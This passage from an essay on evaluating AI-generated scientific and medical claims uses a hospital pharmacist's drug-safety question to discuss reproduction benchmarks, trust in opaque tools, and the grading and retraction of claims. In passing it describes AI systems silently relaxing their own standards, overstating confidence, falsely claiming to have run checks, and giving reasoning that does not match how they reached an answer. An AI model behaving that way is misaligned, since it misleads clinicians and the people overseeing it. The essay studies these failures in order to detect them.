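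Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tried to separate the two kinds of failure. They chose one result from each of 100 NeurIPS papers, fixed in advance what would count as reproducing it, and confirmed which materials the papers' authors had released. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best when the code, data and trained weights were all available, reproducing 41 per cent of the results, and when agents had to train the model themselves, reproducing 27 per cent. Muse Spark 1.2 did best when agents had to write the code, with 15 per cent. Failed attempts stopped after using, on average, only 29 per cent of their computing budget. More capable models than the four tested already existed.

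Errors in the papers may still explain some of the failures, because confirming that the materials exist doesn't confirm that the published number is right. But these success rates are low enough that a failure is only weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 20 per cent of published results are false, and an agent reproduces 41 per cent of sound results and appears to reproduce 2 per cent of false ones. A failed attempt then raises the chance that a particular result is false from 20 per cent to only 29 per cent, while a successful attempt lowers it to about 1 per cent. If the agent could reproduce 90 per cent of sound results, a failure would raise the chance to 71 per cent.

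Having different teams repeat a reproduction attempt can reveal when the checker is at fault. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes an event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers. Where two teams disagreed after testing the same claim under the same conditions, at least one must have been wrong.

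At the same event, teams falsified or contested at least one claim in 23 per cent of the papers. There were about 16 claims per paper. If the teams tested all of them and their errors were independent, wrongly rejecting just 1.6 per cent of true claims would be enough to produce that figure. The organizers re-verified every claimed falsification, which makes this explanation less likely.

Before relying on an agent to reproduce results, the hospital can calibrate it on results that several laboratories have already reproduced and on copies of them in which someone has changed a number. This is affordable for small studies, but SAI estimated that fully rerunning an ICML oral paper would cost a median of about $8,900 and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive paper.

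Confirming a specific discrepancy can take less work than a full rerun. One of the ICML papers claimed that its method trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but SAI found that the released version had trained 6.31 per cent. Anyone with the files can check SAI's figure by counting the parameters, so the check doesn't depend on how reliably SAI's agents reproduce experiments.

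## Deciding whether to trust the system

Once the hospital knows how often its checks go wrong, the pharmacist can decide whether to accept a particular answer. The hospital must also decide which questions it can leave to the system without checking each answer. People call both decisions "trusting the AI", but they need different evidence, and both differ from the trust a pharmacist has in a colleague.

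### Accepting, relying and trusting

To accept one checked claim, the pharmacist needs the external check's result and error rates. The system's record matters only because it affects how likely the claim was to be true before the check.

Relying on the system for a kind of claim means using its answers without checking each one. This requires a success rate for that kind of question, measured under the current standard, and regular spot checks to show that the rate still holds. With the system's success rates at 98 per cent on routine questions and 68 per cent on unusual ones, the hospital might rely on it for routine questions only.

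Trusting a person involves more than relying on them. Philosophers widely accept that only someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can disappoint us. A pharmacist who trusts a colleague expects her to be honest and to take care because other people depend on her. The pharmacist can judge whether that trust is justified by how the colleague has behaved, especially when a mistake was embarrassing to admit, and by whether her employer would investigate if she were careless. This trust also extends to situations that nobody has tested. The colleague has a reason to stop and ask about a strange prescription that no rule covers, whereas a system's success rate gives no evidence about how it will handle questions unlike those in the test.

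### Whether trust applies to an opaque tool

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that no current account fits both the way scientists trust each other and the way they now use AI. In modern research, no single member of a team can check all the work. A biologist may lack the training to redo a statistician's analysis, so must trust the statistician not to invent data or cut corners. Peer review and good records reduce the risk, but they also involve trusting the reviewers and record-keepers.

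This account used to cover scientific instruments. A scientist who doesn't understand a microscope can trust its designers, who understand it and can take responsibility for it. But some AI tools compute in ways too fast and complex for anyone, including their developers, to follow. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for such a tool. Scientists depend on it much as they depend on a colleague, but it can't be held responsible as a colleague can.

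Koskinen considers several earlier philosophical accounts that might solve this problem and finds each inadequate. Durán and Formanek's reliability indicators describe well how scientists come to use opaque programs, but leave out who is responsible. Ronald Giere treats the Hubble telescope as part of a large system that produces knowledge, in which only the people are agents and bear responsibility. Some of them look after the equipment, but nobody can do that job fully for an opaque classifier. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard argue that a person and a tool can form one extended agent, provided the person can respond if something goes wrong. A scientist will notice when a classifier labels a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake and so fail to respond to it.

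Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement, since people don't normally monitor their own memories either. John Zerilli and colleagues object to demanding more transparency from machines than human decision-makers can offer. Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept the hidden workings of a mind as justification. A chemist who gets an idea in a dream still has to support it with an experiment that others can examine. If an opaque tool's output is the only support for a claim, others may have no comparable evidence to examine.

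Koskinen allows one large exception, agreeing with Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when an AI tool only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it by other means. A pharmacist who accepts a claim because a trial supports it is in that position, so the argument applies only when people rely on unchecked answers.

People can defend using something without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They could defend prescribing it because they had seen its effects in many patients. A hospital can likewise defend its decision to use an AI system by publishing the results of its tests on that system. Those results justify relying on the system for the kind of question tested, though they don't explain any single answer.

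Koskinen's point about values is harder to answer. Scientists have to make value judgements, such as how much bleeding makes a combination unsafe, and they trust their colleagues to make acceptable ones. A model can pick up such a threshold in training without anyone having chosen it. The hospital can set its own threshold and compare the system's errors across groups of patients, but it will find only the biases it looks for. The kind of trust scientists place in colleagues therefore doesn't suit the system, though it does suit the developer and the hospital's staff, who can hide or admit a failed test.

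### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, are more willing to speak of trustworthy machines. They work at Google, which sells AI systems, so they have an interest in the question. They discuss agents that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and change the information people depend on. They say such an agent should show competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. In their functionalist view, an agent that reliably behaves honestly serves the same function as an honest person, whatever its internal states.

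Competence includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up with change. An agent that learns there is a new pope should also update its answers about the Catholic Church's views. Marchal and colleagues want experts and the public to help set agreed thresholds of competence for each field before widespread deployment. Experts could supervise the tests, which should continue as information changes. Tests of the pharmacist's system also have to continue as its standards change.

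They use "falsifiability" to mean that an agent lays out its evidence and reasoning for others to audit and states when its conclusion would no longer hold. The drug claim, for example, might no longer hold if a large trial found more than 1 serious bleed per 1,000 patients. The agent should also state which rule it used to call the claim "well supported". Marchal and colleagues concede that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. The pharmacist can still test the stated condition by giving a copy of the system an invented trial report that meets it and checking whether the answer changes.

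The virtues include truthfulness, admitting ignorance and revising beliefs in response to evidence. Quick revision isn't always a virtue in a system that can change its standards, because the system may be relaxing its rule whenever too few answers pass. To tell the difference, the hospital could give one copy of the system a report that supports its answer, give another copy an equally strong report against it, and compare how far each copy's confidence moves. To test whether the system admits ignorance, the hospital could ask about 100 drugs that don't exist and count how often it reports having no information. Good results would justify wider reliance, but they wouldn't make the system answerable for its mistakes.

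The framework needs more caution in how it treats agents that may come to know more than people in some field. Marchal and colleagues would judge these agents by the plausibility, testability and internal consistency of their reasoning instead of by accuracy. But a model can produce plausible, consistent reasoning for a false claim. Of the three criteria, only testability can bring in outside evidence, and only if someone runs the test.

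### A check that goes out of date

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) defines mathematically when a system may rely on a message. The title comes from Magritte's painting of a pipe, which is not itself a pipe. Similarly, a form may not be ready even if a message says it is, and the message does not give permission to submit it.

Anyone can rely on a message for a claim only if the message asserts that claim. The message must also be available to the system, its source information must follow from the selected sources, and the claim must follow from the accepted knowledge of the field. At each of these levels, the rules might support a statement, its negation, both or neither, and they must support the statement without supporting its negation. The source must also support that particular claim. Before the system acts, it also needs current evidence and authority, and the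 policy must permit the action.

Their worked example is an app that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. For any draft d of her application, the app uses the rule

PictureOK(d) and FormComplete(d) and Confirmed(d) → Ready(d).

| Time | Event | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 0–3 | Oma chooses a UK renewal, the picture and form checks pass, and she confirms draft 0 | All three conditions hold for draft 0 |
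| 5 | The app proposes "draft 0 is ready" | Accepted |
| 6 | Oma edits the form, which creates draft 1 | Nothing has recorded the edit yet |
| 7 | A service records the edit | The old form check is stale |
| 9 | The app proposes "draft 1 is ready", citing the old checks | Rejected |

The old check is still true of draft 0, but draft 1 needs its own picture check, form check and confirmation. At time 5, the app's neural component could also have returned "draft 1 is ready" from the same messages. The app's safeguard would have rejected that output because neither the sources nor the accepted knowledge supported it.

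If Oma makes her edit before time 5 and nothing records it, the app's files look the same as if she had changed nothing. Alglave and Cousot prove that a safeguard that never wrongly accepts can accept only if every situation that fits its observations would pass. So the safeguard here must refuse or look at the draft again.

The method relies on people to supply the accepted knowledge and to list which events make which checks stale, and Alglave and Cousot don't claim to verify either. If the hospital returns its system to the two-trial rule, labels from the one-trial period will still count as current unless someone has listed a change of standard as an event that makes labels stale.

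### Diagnosis without a foundation

*The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) offers 20 "lenses" for examining AI answers, each aimed at one way an answer can seem better supported than it is. Users ask how an answer came about before asking whether it is true. They end up with flags, notes, maps of contradictions and logs of any point where they stopped the process, rather than a verdict. Kelly thinks people can see a problem clearly enough to act on it without first settling what knowledge ultimately rests on.

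Users of one lens look for "confidence laundering", in which uncertainty turns into apparent certainty. They change or remove evidence and see whether the model's confidence changes. The pharmacist could delete the only relevant trial from the system's files and ask again. If the label is still "well supported", it probably didn't depend on the trial. Kelly also looks for shifts in a term's meaning over time, as happened with "well supported" when the rule changed.

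Users typically run the Suite by telling the model to apply it to a passage. Kelly warns that a model's claim to have used a lens is not evidence that it did. A flag can still be useful, because the pharmacist can check whatever it points to. A report with no flags means little when the same model made the mistake and did the diagnosis. Deleting the trial by hand avoids this weakness. The Suite leaves the final judgement to people, so the pharmacist still needs a way to decide what to tell a patient.

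### Four grades and their wording

By grading an answer, the pharmacist can use it without overstating it. The system's own label doesn't count towards the grade.

| Grade | What it requires | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Independent checks agree, a false claim would very rarely pass them all, and no serious challenge is open | "A and B together cause serious bleeding in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000." |
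| Well supported | The support traces back to relevant observations, and the claim has passed an external check with known error rates | "A 30-day trial supports a rate below 1 in 1,000." |
| Worth testing | There is some real evidence, with a gap that the pharmacist can name | "The rate may be below 1 in 1,000, but nobody has followed patients for 30 days." |
| Unsupported | No evidence traces back to observation, or the evidence counts against the claim | "The system proposed this, and we have found no evidence for it." |

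An unsupported claim may still be true, so if a trial has refuted a claim, the pharmacist should say that instead of using the wording in the table. A claim that counts as known can still be revised. How rare a false pass has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An unchecked answer to a routine question could count as well supported because the system answers 98 per cent of such questions correctly, provided the pharmacist states that rate. It wouldn't count as known, because 1 such answer in 50 is wrong.

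The pharmacist's claim about 30 days of treatment changes grade as evidence arrives.

| New evidence | What it adds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The system answers "yes" and cites two reviews that cite each other | No observation of any patient | Unsupported |
| A trial finds no serious bleeding in 4,000 patients over 7 days | Real evidence, but not about the other 23 days | Worth testing |
| The hospital's 30-day trial finds 5 serious bleeds in 12,000 patients | A count this low would occur about 2% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 | Well supported |
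| Another hospital's 30-day trial finds 4 in 12,000 | A count this low would occur about 0.8% of the time at that rate | Known |

Together the two larger trials found 9 serious bleeds in 24,000 patients. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a total that low would occur less than once in 2,000 attempts. The second trial also used different staff and laboratories, so a counting mistake at the first hospital would probably not affect it.

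### When to withdraw trust

If a standard changes and nobody retests the system, the hospital should stop relying on unchecked answers of the kind the change affects. Claims that passed an external check keep their grades, as long as the check didn't use the changed standard.

A lost record calls for a different response. Alglave and Cousot distinguish citations whose source is missing from evidence that was never there and evidence that is out of date. If the hospital loses a trial's data, the claim may still be true, but nobody can re-examine the data, so the pharmacist should regrade the claim on the remaining evidence. Losing the log of changes to the system is worse, because it casts doubt on every unchecked answer since the last version the hospital can identify.

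If the system's output dismisses a failed check without independent evidence, for example by attributing a bleed to aspirin that no blood test found, the hospital should still count the bleed as a failed check and stop using the system to judge such reports. The system has only made an error. If the developer's staff offer the same excuse, however, they may have betrayed the hospital's trust, so the hospital also has a reason to doubt their other assurances.

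Suppose the second hospital used an AI system to read its patients' notes, and the log shows that the system narrowed its definition of serious bleeding halfway through the trial. Because nobody retested the system after this change, the pharmacist sets the trial aside, and the claim drops from "known" to "well supported". Doctors then reread all the notes using the original definition and find 7 serious bleeds instead of 4. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a count of 7 or fewer would occur about 9 per cent of the time, so the second trial is no longer convincing by itself. The combined total of 12 in 24,000 still favours the claim, which stays at "well supported".

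### Finding and reopening dependent claims

Other claims may rest on the trial too. The hospital can find them if it stores each claim with a list of its supports. Software marks every claim that lists the suspect trial, then every claim that lists one of those, and so on until it finds no more. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a program that tracked reasons this way and called it a truth maintenance system.

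| Claim | Support on file | Status while doctors reread the notes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B cause serious bleeding in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 | Both 30-day trials | Well supported |
| Patients on A and B don't need weekly blood counts | The claim above, graded as known | Reopened |
| A and B are safe together after a stomach ulcer | Bleeding counts for 900 ulcer patients in the second trial | Unsupported |
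| A and B together don't raise blood pressure | Blood-pressure readings from the second trial | Unchanged |

The blood-pressure claim keeps its grade because the new definition of bleeding didn't affect those readings. Under Alglave and Cousot's definition, an event can make a check stale for one claim but not for another.

Nobody should cite a reopened claim at its old grade. The pharmacist regrades the claims closest to the suspect trial first, because the others depend on them. If two claims support only each other, at least one needs evidence from elsewhere before either can be restored.

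The software can find only the dependencies that someone recorded. In the passport example, the app stores a clear scan and a blurred one as the same thumbnail, so it doesn't show whether the digits were readable. Similarly, a database that stores only the words "well supported" doesn't show which rule an answer met. Suppose 850 answers have that label, 250 of them under the one-trial rule. The hospital can reopen just those 250 if it recorded the rule with each label, but otherwise it has to reopen all 850.

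Some of those answers will already have reached doctors and patients. Marchal and colleagues propose public logs of significant model updates and retractions of outputs that prove false. The hospital also needs to record who received each answer, so it can tell the doctor who stopped ordering weekly blood counts that the question is open again.
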